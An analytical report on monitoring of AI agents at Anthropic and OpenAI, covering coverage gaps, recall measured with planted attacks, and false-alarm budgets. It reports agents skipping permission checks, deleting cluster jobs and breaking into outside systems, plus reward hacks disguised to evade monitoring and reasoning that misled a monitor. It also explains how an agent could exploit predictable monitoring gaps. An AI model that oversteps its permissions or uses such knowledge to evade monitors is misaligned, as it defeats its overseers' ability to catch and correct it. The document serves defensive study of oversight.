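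Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. At the time of the August report, its offline monitoring did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. On 31 August, Anthropic added that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls should help more than another monitor would, because a monitor cannot act on sessions that never reach it.

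In the longer term, Anthropic wants what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to analyse them. thezvi thinks the company is not close to meeting all its goals in this area. To know when the logs are complete, Anthropic would need a count of agent activity from outside the monitoring system. Records of how much computing its models used could provide this. If the models produced a billion tokens on a cluster and the logs contain 900 million, a tenth of the activity is missing, and staff can start looking for it.

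### When a gap acts like lower recall

Anthropic argues that the known gaps in its monitoring are less serious than they might seem. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, they did not mention the real ones. Anthropic therefore thinks these models would be unlikely to exploit the weaknesses competently unless someone put the details in their prompt, and that the missing coverage is probably closer to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a hole that a model could use reliably. By August it had the same result for two newer models, Mythos 5 and an internal model known as Model 2.

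A monitor's overall recall depends on its recall on the activity it reads, *r*, and the share of harmful acts that fall in the activity it doesn't read, *q*. Overall recall is (1 − *q*)*r*. If the monitor leaves 20% of activity unread and harmful acts are equally common in the read and unread parts, *q* is also 20%. With an *r* of 90%, overall recall is then 72%. That is a fairly mild loss, especially if the agent attempts harm more than once. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.28³, or about 98%.

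If 60% of the harmful acts fall in the gap instead, recall drops to 36%. If all of them do, recall is zero no matter how many attempts are made. Activity coverage is 80% in all of these cases, so a company cannot tell from that figure which case it is in.

An agent that could predict the gap could push *q* towards 100%. Anthropic's evidence that its models cannot do this is helpful but limited. A model that fails to name a weakness when asked might still find it while working on the system, and a model concealing its knowledge would give the same answers as one that had none. Anthropic accepts that some prompts could contain the relevant details and that its defences rely significantly on obscurity. It also says they would work less well if a skilled adversary had planted instructions for defeating them in a model's training data, though it considers this very unlikely.

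The argument seems reasonable for the models that Anthropic tested in April, but it will get weaker as models become better at working out how companies watch them. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR, in its work on OpenAI, wants monitoring to "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by the company's own agents. A system that depends on the agent not knowing where the gaps are would not meet that standard.

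A more immediate problem is that harm may be more common in unmonitored activity even if no agent is scheming, because of the kind of work done there. Anthropic describes cybersecurity evaluations as unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the summer's incidents, because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Yet most evaluations were outside Anthropic's offline monitoring in April. The unlogged agents that deleted jobs were working on a very sensitive cluster under instructions that nobody had updated. Unusual or neglected setups may well be harder to monitor and more likely to go wrong.

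Two examples are not enough to estimate *q*, but they make it hard to assume that the gaps are unrelated to harm. Asking models to guess the weaknesses does not address this problem, because the agents in these cases did not need to know about any gap.

Reading a small random sample of agents' activity is a good way to find common bad habits but a very poor defence against a single serious act. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor will almost certainly miss a harmful step that happens once. If agents repeat the step about 1,500 times, the monitor has a 95% chance of reading at least one instance. On an excluded surface, the chance is zero however often the behaviour occurs. Where one act could do lasting damage, the company needs to read nearly everything or block the act beforehand.

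### Whether companies should publish their gaps

Anthropic describes its most important gaps in detail only in the unredacted versions of its reports. It says public details could end up in future search results and training data. This is a stronger case for secrecy than most companies have, because the possible attacker is a model that learns from public text. Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. OpenAI's outside testers similarly gave the company a 61-page report, and Rein and Kaufman published a much shorter account.

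The public cannot read about the worst known weaknesses, so most people have to take the company's word for how serious the gaps are, which can be difficult. In its April assessment, Anthropic wrote that the new vulnerabilities a METR staff member found after three weeks of attacking the monitoring system were not as severe as the ones it already knew about. thezvi initially found this reassuring, then decided that it was not, because it means the worst known weaknesses are more serious than anything new that a skilled tester found in three weeks.

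Secrecy also keeps other companies from learning about weaknesses they may share. According to The Next Web, Anthropic discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. A developer that reads about the contractor chats, for example, can check within days whether any of its own settings turns off the recording of flags.

Publishing the rate at which a monitor samples actions is much safer than publishing the rule that exempts certain sessions from monitoring. An agent that learns a monitor reads a random 25% of its actions still doesn't know which ones, but it could use the exemption rule to identify exactly which sessions are unmonitored. A list of sampling rates would still reveal the least-watched surfaces, though a company could limit this by grouping its surfaces broadly. METR did this quite well in its published estimates for OpenAI, which report that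 perhaps 6% to 25% of one kind of traffic was ineligible for monitoring, without identifying the traffic.

A company could reasonably publish such figures now, including the share of its most sensitive agent activity that no monitor reads. It could withhold the exact rules until it has closed the gaps, after which there is much less reason to keep them secret. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm the fixes. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but as Cross points out, the people who found the vulnerabilities have not verified the fixes.

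## Measuring recall with planted attacks

A company that knows how much activity its monitor reads still has to measure what share of the harm in that activity the monitor catches. It cannot measure this from ordinary traffic, because nobody reads every unflagged transcript.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts works poorly when harm is rare. If one unflagged transcript in 100,000 is harmful, a team that reads 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones, even though the monitor is missing 100 in every ten million.

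A company can search its archive with AI instead, but the search can also miss cases. In September 2026 Anthropic described its search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The small number is reassuring, but it leaves very few real cases for testing a monitor.

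OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if employees flag only the 20 most blatant of 100 harmful transcripts, a monitor that flags those 20 and 20 of the others flags everything the employees flagged but has a recall of only 40%.

### Substitutes for real cases

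Companies therefore rely on planted attacks. The testers know which cases are harmful, so they can count the misses.

The easiest kind of planted attack to produce is a synthetic transcript. Testers can have a model write one, or they can tell an agent to carry out a harmful task in a test environment. They can produce hundreds of these transcripts and cover harms that have never happened, but an agent following instructions may not behave like one that misbehaves on its own.

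Researchers can also train a model to misbehave instead of instructing it to. Anthropic trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to undermine the company, and its output-reading monitor flagged all three. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result mainly shows that the monitor detects open sabotage.

Replaying a past incident through a monitor has the great advantage of using real behaviour. However, only discovered incidents are available, and the company may have designed the monitor with them in mind. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the summer's break-ins, but the company built them after those incidents. Although failing this test would be worrying, passing it is little evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

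A company can also insert harmful cases into a day's real traffic and see which ones reach a person. This is the closest equivalent to security teams running an attack technique on their own machines and waiting for the alarm. Both can test the logging as well as the detector if the planted case enters at the start of the pipeline. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic was not recording flags, one planted request for help with a biological weapon could have exposed the fault within days.

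A security team can plant realistic attacks more easily than a team testing an AI monitor, because a command leaves much the same log entry whether an attacker or a tester runs it. Many AI monitors also read the agent's reasoning, which can change a great deal when the agent is acting on a tester's instructions.

Other industries also test people with planted cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites airport security, where the US authorities project fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI companies, but warn that they would probably overstate the real detection rate, because both people and AI models behave differently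 when they suspect a test.

### Anthropic's results by type of test

Anthropic's April 2026 update gives the most detailed public recall figures for a monitor of internal agents. Its main results are for the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. An early version of this monitor gave its verdict immediately, while the version in use by April reasons before giving one.

| Test | Early version | April version |
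|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attacks that models generated against the monitor | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
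| Minimal-LinuxBench, agent succeeded at the harmful task | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |

The 100% shows that the monitor recognises dangerous behaviour in examples written by a model. These examples may be more blatant than anything a careful agent would do, so the result is weak evidence about difficult cases. Humans wrote the five transcripts from the internal exercise, but five are too few to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one.

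The seven internal transcripts are the only real cases in the table. The newer version flagged one fewer of them, which could easily be chance. Still, 5 of 7 is much less reassuring than 100%, and these cases had already attracted attention, so they cannot show how well the monitor catches behaviour that nobody noticed.

The result of 14 out of 15 is encouraging for attacks that current models can devise, but it does not extend to attacks by skilled people. In a three-week exercise, a METR staff member designed attacks, the strongest of which got past both versions of the monitor almost every time. The exercise also left Anthropic with a collection of transcripts containing covert attacks, according to METR (2026). Anthropic can use these transcripts to retest each new version of the monitor, though they will become less informative if the company keeps adjusting the monitor to catch the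 same attacks.

The SHADE-Arena rows count attempts at a harmful side task, while the Minimal-LinuxBench row counts only the 69 transcripts in which the agent succeeded. Successful attacks matter more to a company. Anthropic also considers Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test, closer to its own internal work than SHADE-Arena is. The improvement from 70% to 93% is probably real, since the 95% intervals (roughly 57% to 80% and 84% to 98%) do not overlap.

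Both of these tests may overstate the monitor's recall. The agent's instructions contain what it has to keep secret, and Anthropic thinks this may make the agent more likely to give itself away. However, when Anthropic removed direct discussion of the side goal from the agents' reasoning in SHADE-Arena transcripts, the output-reading monitor flagged 97% of them, compared with 96% before. The monitor evidently does not depend on outright confessions, at least in this set.

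MonitorBench Hard is a set of 20 difficult transcripts for testing monitors. Anthropic ran each three times, giving 60 verdicts. The repeats show how consistent the monitor is, but the test still covers only 20 attacks.

### The drop on long transcripts

Agents that work for hours produce very long transcripts, and monitors do worse on them. Anthropic measured this by surrounding the MonitorBench attacks with blocks of harmless activity, each 200,000 tokens long (roughly 150,000 words).

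| Harmless activity added | Early version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before the attack | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

The attacks are the same in each row, so the longer transcripts are very likely what lowers recall. The bottom row is the least like Anthropic's real system, as the company points out. The real monitor runs many times during one transcript, so it would usually read a harmful action soon after it happened rather than 200,000 tokens later. With a quarter of actions sampled, the next reading is on average about three actions away. The middle row is therefore a better guide to the current system, and the fall from 87% to 63% is still serious.

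Length mattered less on Anthropic's own test set, which includes the synthetic, staff-made and real internal transcripts. The April version flagged 87% of these with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens added, while the early version fell from 81% at 200,000 to 77% at 400,000. Anthropic gives no result for the whole set without added tokens, so the full effect of length is hard to judge.

A company that tests on short transcripts should at least adjust its recall estimate for the length of its real ones. If 40% of harmful acts happened in long sessions, and the monitor's recall was 63% in those sessions and 87% in shorter ones, its overall recall would be about 77%.

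### How much a test of five can show

Anthropic tested the second stage of the pipeline by inserting the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic. The pipeline surfaced four of them, which gives an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

To find the lower limit, let *p* be the pipeline's true recall and ask how small *p* could be before four or more successes became very unlikely. The usual cutoff is a probability of 2.5%:

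5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.28.

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the probability of losing at least one of the five is also 0.025. Solving 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.99.

The test was still worth running, because it showed that Anthropic's filter can clearly tell attacks like these from ordinary false alarms. The second stage discards 95% of the flags it receives, and a filter that discarded the same share at random would keep at least four of five attacks only about once in 33,000 tries. The test does not show whether the filter discards one attack in twenty or one in two.

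A larger test would measure recall more precisely with fairly little extra work. If the pipeline surfaced 80 of 100 planted transcripts, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. To show with 95% confidence that the pipeline misses fewer than 5% of attacks, a company would need to plant 59 attacks and catch every one. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would need to plant 299 and catch them all.

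These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but planted attacks often are not. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured a miss rate of 23% on one set of 100 transcripts. If the transcripts had been independent, the interval would have been about 15% to 32%. But many of them shared the same tasks, and the monitor's verdicts could vary between runs. Allowing for both widened the interval to 11% to 37%.

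The choice of tasks also affects the average. In a closely related set of attacks, the monitor missed 74% of the transcripts for one harmful task and none for two others. When the researchers made the attacks in another way, it missed none for the first task and a third for one of the other two. A team that tested only one or two kinds of harm could have reported very different results depending on which it chose. Anthropic's five transcripts all came from a single exercise, so they may provide even less information than five unrelated attacks would.

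### Counting what reaches a person

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks, a filter keeps 80% of the flagged ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of those that reach them. Recall for the whole system is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, but a company that published only its monitor's recall would report 90%.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct overall recall only if each stage's rate is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. Testing the stages separately can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all harm is sabotage and half is accidental destruction, and the company gets the rates above by testing all three stages only on sabotage. If the filter discards every case of accidental destruction, overall recall is 32%, even though each published rate was correct for the cases in its test.

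For example, Mythos Preview twice deleted cluster jobs by accident, and a later stage dropped both incidents after the first stage had flagged them. A test made up only of severe sabotage would probably not have revealed this problem. The pipeline did surface several of the most dangerous actions during the model's internal use, along with some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

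Anthropic has not measured the whole chain with difficult attacks. It tested the second stage on flags from the prompt-reading monitor but not on flags from the output-reading monitor. It also changes the filters regularly without checking the effect on recall, so a result from April could be out of date within weeks. Repeating the same small test after each change would be an easy improvement.

GovAI mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. The test with five inserted transcripts partly addresses this criticism, but the sample is too small to answer it well. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective either Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring is overall, and it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

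GovAI wants companies to publish four figures, on coverage, human review, escalation and delay. These would fill much of this gap, especially because GovAI wants coverage broken down by type of deployment. Its fifth recommendation is to make planted attacks similar to attacks that might really occur, because otherwise outsiders can learn very little from the review and escalation figures.

Pistillo and colleagues would combine most of this into one number, the share of planted flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Testers would plant flaws across all agent activity, including activity that no monitor reads, so gaps in coverage would count as misses. A single number is harder to present selectively, but the company can't tell from it what to repair. If the testers record how far each planted flaw gets, they can publish both this number and GovAI's breakdown from the same exercise.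 Any such test should include the reviewers, since Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well reviewers perform.

### Whether planted attacks resemble real ones

GovAI's recommendation about realism is the hardest to meet. Griffin and colleagues tested it with a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production, running on GPT-5.4. They kept the agent's setting and the harmful tasks fixed and changed only how they produced the attacks, and the measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%.

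The miss rate depended largely on how much effort the researchers put into their attacks. With one method, it rose from 0.5% to 20.8% as they refined the attacks. They had also spent several weeks with little success before finding three ways to produce attacks that the monitor often missed. A team that relied on the simple attacks from earlier work would have reported a recall of at least 99.5% and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

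Even 23% is not an upper limit, because the researchers developed their attacks against substitute monitors, not the one they were measuring. Their agent was also less capable than the monitor, whereas companies usually run agents at least as capable as their monitors. In a second test environment, however, three of the four ways of making attacks produced miss rates below 1%, and the fourth reached 16%.

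A realistic test needs to reproduce the signs a monitor would see in a real attack, but planted attacks can add signs of their own. Testers commonly give an agent a "main task" and a "side task", then remove those instructions before the monitor reads the transcript. The agent may still mention its "side task", and monitors often quote that phrase when they explain a flag. This makes recall look higher than it would be against an agent without such instructions. Griffin and colleagues found other artefacts that made a monitor less likely to flag an attack, so removing the obvious giveaways does not guarantee a fair test.

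For this reason, they want companies to supply a "legitimacy argument", an explicit explanation of why results on planted attacks support a conclusion about real ones. A common argument is that the test is harder than reality, so a monitor that does well on it should do at least as well in practice. But it is difficult to show that a test was hard when the monitor passed it, and when the monitor fails, the company can dismiss the test as unrealistically hard.

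Anthropic used a version of this second approach to test the separate monitoring it uses during reinforcement learning. The monitoring reliably caught about 90% of reward hacks, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. A model then tried to disguise each detected hack. With one attempt per hack, none fell below the threshold for a severe issue, but with up to 50 attempts, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistic because it does not train its models against this monitoring, so they get no comparable practice. That argument is reasonable, but it would no longer hold if Anthropic started training against the monitoring, and it is less convincing for a monitor that future models can read about.

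Three of the real break-ins provide a check on these results. Anthropic replayed them through the first stage of its offline monitoring, by then running on Claude Opus 4.8, combined with a second-stage filter. The monitor flagged about 50% of the agent's actions during the attack involving Claude Opus 4.7, but about 1% during the one involving Claude Mythos 5, roughly the rate at which the April version flagged ordinary internal traffic. Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, whose misalignment concerned it most.

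The agent's written reasoning had misled the monitor. Hiding that reasoning raised the flag rate on the same incident to about 50%. Griffin and colleagues knew of no published method of planting attacks that had produced this kind of reasoning, and no earlier test of a monitor had exposed the weakness. The monitor flagged the remaining incident, which involved an internal research model, but probably only because the agent noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

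Three incidents cannot give a recall rate, but they show that monitors can have very different weaknesses. Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, but only 7% in the incident with the internal research model, which the offline monitor flagged. A company that uses both kinds of monitor should run the same planted attacks through both and count how many both miss, because separate recall rates do not show how much the misses overlap.

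## False alarms, rare events and the review budget

A monitor that flagged every transcript would catch every planted attack, so a recall figure means little without the number of harmless transcripts the monitor flags. When harm is very rare, even an accurate monitor will flag far more harmless transcripts than harmful ones.

### Why most flags are false

How many flags are false depends on prevalence, the share of all transcripts that are harmful. Write π for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags a share π*r* of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)*f*, so

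precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working out how likely something is after seeing a sign of it.

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 9 of the harmful transcripts and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Precision is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%, so reviewers would have to read about 1,100 flagged transcripts to find each harmful one. If one transcript in 100 were harmful instead of one in 100,000, the same monitor would have a precision of 48%.

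People tend to ignore how rare something is when they judge evidence for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) showed how much this matters for computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

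The security example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at the same false-positive rate, 58% of the alarms are still real. Axelsson concludes in the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in such a detector's performance.

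The same is true of the monitor in the example. Raising its recall from 90% to 100% would add one true flag to the existing 10,000 flags, whereas lowering its false-positive rate could greatly reduce the total.

| False-positive rate | False flags per million transcripts | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 15% |
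| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

If people can read only about 50 of these transcripts, the monitor's false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than its starting rate.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an event is harmless when no alarm sounds, which is always close to 100%. In the example, 99.9999% of the unflagged transcripts are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.999% if the monitor never flagged anything. A company that reported how few of its unflagged transcripts were harmful would therefore tell outsiders almost nothing about its monitor.

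These results depend on guesses about prevalence. Axelsson described the network's intrusion rate as a subjective estimate, and companies know even less about how often their agents do serious harm. Review capacity is a more practical starting point, because companies know how much their staff can read.

### Two kinds of budget

A false-positive budget is the number of false alarms a security team will accept in a given period. Axelsson considers a limit of 100 a day. The example network has about 100,000 events a day, counting each group of ten records as one event, so this limit allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would stay within the limit but still be nearly useless, because only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

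A review budget is the number or share of cases that people can examine, whether or not those cases are harmful. AI control researchers call it the audit budget. In the million-transcript example, the monitor flags 1% of the harmless transcripts and 1.0009% of all transcripts. The two percentages are nearly the same because almost every flagged transcript is a false alarm.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses this near-equality to connect its work to AI control. An influential 2024 control study let people audit 2% of all the agent's work, while Pramod and colleagues limit the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor may flag. A company can apply their limit without knowing how common misuse is, because it can set the threshold using ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

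The two budgets differ when harm is common. In a test set where half the transcripts are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 45.5% of everything. Flag rates can also be high in real work. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat to obtain. People had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and even before the freeze, faults had been arriving faster than staff could deal with them. A more precise monitor would not have solved that problem, because many of the flags were correct.

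When the review budget is tiny, harmful transcripts take up a noticeable share of it. If reviewers can read exactly 50 transcripts and 9 of those are harmful, there is room for only 41 false alarms, so the false-positive rate has to be 0.004% rather than 0.005%. That difference is probably smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.005%, a company would need to run it on about 60,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm, but companies have plenty of harmless transcripts.

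### Comparing monitors at the same budget

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, largely written by an AI model. In some, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In others, an agent follows a malicious instruction contained in an email or web page it reads. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They reported each monitor's recall at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%.

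Fixing the false-positive rate keeps a monitor from looking better just because it flags more. It also avoids a problem with the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision depends on prevalence, so F1 does too. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful. On the million transcripts with 10 harmful ones, its F1 is 0.002. The monitor distinguishes harmful transcripts from harmless ones equally well in both cases, but F1 is higher on the test set because its designers included a much larger share of harmful transcripts. Recall and the false-positive rate do not change with that share, as long as the harmful and harmless cases stay similar.

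Another common measure, AUC, avoids the prevalence problem. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. But AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more transcripts than anyone could read. On the split-up requests, two monitors running on the same model had nearly the same AUC (0.904 and 0.911), but at the 10% limit one caught 78% of the harmful transcripts and the other caught 94%.

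A 10% limit on false alarms is still far too high for a company that monitors its own agents, because it allows 100,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. A monitor that does well at 10% may do badly at 0.005%, where only its most confident scores count. The benchmark could not measure such a low rate, since its main set of split-up requests contains only 583 harmless transcripts and a single false alarm is already about 0.2% of them. The 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues chose is reasonable for comparing research monitors, but a company should report recall at the false alarm rate its reviewers can handle.

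### When no threshold fits the budget

Some monitors cannot meet a budget at any useful threshold. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless transcripts a 10. With the threshold at 10, its false-positive rate is 3%. With any higher threshold it flags nothing, so it cannot catch anything at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum rate, here 3%, the saturation floor.

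The floors in their results are often much higher than 3%. In one experimental two-step monitor, one model summarised the untrusted content and another gave the verdict. This monitor gave the top suspicion score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, mostly because the summary biased the second model towards a high score. On the malicious-instruction transcripts, the lowest false-positive rates that two other monitors could reach were 63% and 86%. The harmless transcripts in that set also contain a malicious instruction, but the agent refuses it. These monitors scored how dangerous the conversation looked, so they gave the top suspicion score even when the agent had behaved well.

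When asked to rate only what the agent was doing, the monitor with the 63% floor caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit. Adjusting the threshold could not have achieved this, because the harmful and harmless transcripts had the same score under the original question.

Finer scores can also help. For most of their monitors, the researchers averaged five scores per message, so a message got a 10 only if all five scores were 10. A team whose floor is above its budget could instead read a random selection of the top-scoring transcripts. With a 3% floor and a 1% budget, it would read about a third of them and miss about two-thirds of the harmful ones.

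Anthropic has a similar problem with some of its safeguards, which it leaves out of its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. These include classifiers that stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with Claude. When Anthropic ran the classifiers on the transcripts of three of the summer's break-ins, every one fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. That counts as perfect recall, but the classifiers would presumably fire on any exercise with similar instructions.

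### Anthropic's weekly reading

In its April 2026 update, Anthropic reported that the monitor reading only the agent's output flagged 1.2% of monitored internal traffic, and the one that also reads prompts flagged 1%. Since nearly all of this traffic is presumably harmless, these figures should be close to the false-positive rates.

The prompt-reading monitor produces about 10,000 flags for every million items it checks. The second stage discards 95% of them, leaving 500. Each week, a summarising tool brings about 30 summaries to a researcher's attention, and researchers read around 50 transcripts by hand. They could read everything that passes the second stage only if the monitor checked no more than about 100,000 items a week. Anthropic's real volume is probably much higher, so the summarising tool also determines which of the remaining items people never see.

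OpenAI's reviewers seem to have had a similar workload. Ellis reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) that the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from OpenAI's first five months of monitoring required human review. That is about 46 a week, and no more than about 0.01% of all sessions. This rate is much lower than the flag rate of Anthropic's first stage, but it counts only cases that OpenAI's system had already graded as moderately severe, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better or that its monitor was more precise. The similar totals may mostly reflect how much a small team can read.

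According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's researchers were still reading about 50 transcripts a week that summer. Anthropic widened its monitoring coverage at the end of August, which sends more flags to the same people. If monitored traffic doubles and the team still reads 50 transcripts a week, the filters have to become twice as selective.

### The price of a better monitor

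Recall and workload can rise together, as they did when Anthropic upgraded its prompt-reading monitor. The early version flagged 0.3% of internal traffic, while the April version, which reasons before giving a verdict, flagged 1%. On successful attacks in Minimal-LinuxBench, recall rose from 70% to 93%.

If these rates applied to a million items, 10 of them harmful, the early version would catch 7 harmful items among about 3,000 flags, and the April version would catch about 9 among 10,000. Each additional catch would come with around 3,000 extra flags, and precision would fall from 0.23% to 0.09%.

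The April version is clearly better if the review budget is unlimited, but it could be worse if the budget is fixed. Suppose the second stage kept every harmful flag and 5% of the others. About 157 flags would remain from the early version and 509 from the April version. If researchers read a random 50 of the remaining flags from either version, they would see on average about 2.2 of the 10 harmful items with the early version and 0.9 with the April version.

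The summarising tool puts the most worrying actions first, so researchers do not choose what to read at random, and a good ranking could preserve all of the upgrade's benefit. The published rates don't show whether it does, because they were measured at a different flag rate for each version, and a fixed budget is meant to prevent such unequal comparisons. For a fair comparison, Anthropic could raise the April version's threshold until it flagged 0.3% of traffic, then measure recall again. Or it could measure what share of planted attacks reaches the 50 transcripts people read under each version. Its test with five planted transcripts comes closest to this second measurement.

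The upgrade was probably still worthwhile. Later stages can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, whereas Anthropic can keep improving its filters.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched a far larger set, roughly 481 million transcripts, for break-ins like the summer's after a smaller search had missed one. The transcripts came from cybersecurity tests, other evaluations, training and elsewhere.

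The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 1.9% of transcripts, or 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed them all and found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. Those four comprised seven runs, because one incident involved four runs against the same target. If each run corresponds to one transcript, about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident.

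The search was feasible only because AI did nearly all of the reviewing. At 50 transcripts a week, people would have needed about 3,500 years to read the flagged ones. Even if Claude had wrongly forwarded only one flag in 1,000 to them, reading those 9,200 transcripts would have taken more than three years at that pace.

A 1.9% flag rate was acceptable for the same reason. A model that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave an address in the transcript, so even a very crude first stage could have high recall. Anthropic's search of its contractor chats for help with biological weapons had a more specific target. According to The Next Web, it flagged only about nine transcripts per million exchanges, whereas the internet search flagged about 19,000 per million transcripts. The right flag rate for a first stage depends on what will happen to the transcripts it flags.

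The search found no fifth incident, which is encouraging but doesn't prove there was none. The search did find all four known incidents, but its recall could still be as low as 40%, using the same 95% interval as for the planted attacks. The four incidents were also not a random sample, since they all came from evaluations built by the same partner. And because the search was designed to find unauthorised internet activity, it would have missed an agent that sabotaged research without going online.

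### When a second stage helps

A second stage is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first stage's. Suppose the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate passes its flags to a second monitor with the same error rates, and their errors are independent. Of the 10 harmful and roughly one million harmless transcripts, about 8 harmful and 100 harmless ones are flagged by both. Recall falls to 81%, but precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and reviewers could read all the flagged transcripts in about two weeks at 50 a week.

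If the second monitor makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes on all 10,009 flags and achieves nothing. Two copies of the same model reading the same transcript may come fairly close to this. In the break-in involving Claude Mythos 5, the agent's reasoning led Anthropic's monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake. A stage that reads only the actions and their results, or that investigates what happened on the affected computer, is more likely to disagree for good reasons.

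Waiting can also provide new information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma as Axelsson's work. Acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting time. A company monitoring AI agents could wait to see whether the same agent triggers another flag before asking a person to look. This would suit repeated minor rule-breaking much better than a single act that does lasting damage.

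A poor filter can make the workload look manageable without catching any more harm. If a filter discards 95% of flags at random, the pile shrinks from about 10,000 to 500, and the 50 transcripts that people read are now a tenth of it instead of half a percent. Yet the chance that any particular harmful transcript gets read is still about one in 200. The filter now discards most of the cases that reviewers previously had no time to read.

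A filter can do this to one kind of harm while working well for another. Anthropic's second stage kept most of the planted attacks but dropped both accidental deletions of cluster jobs. For accidents like these, higher recall in the first stage would not have changed what people saw.

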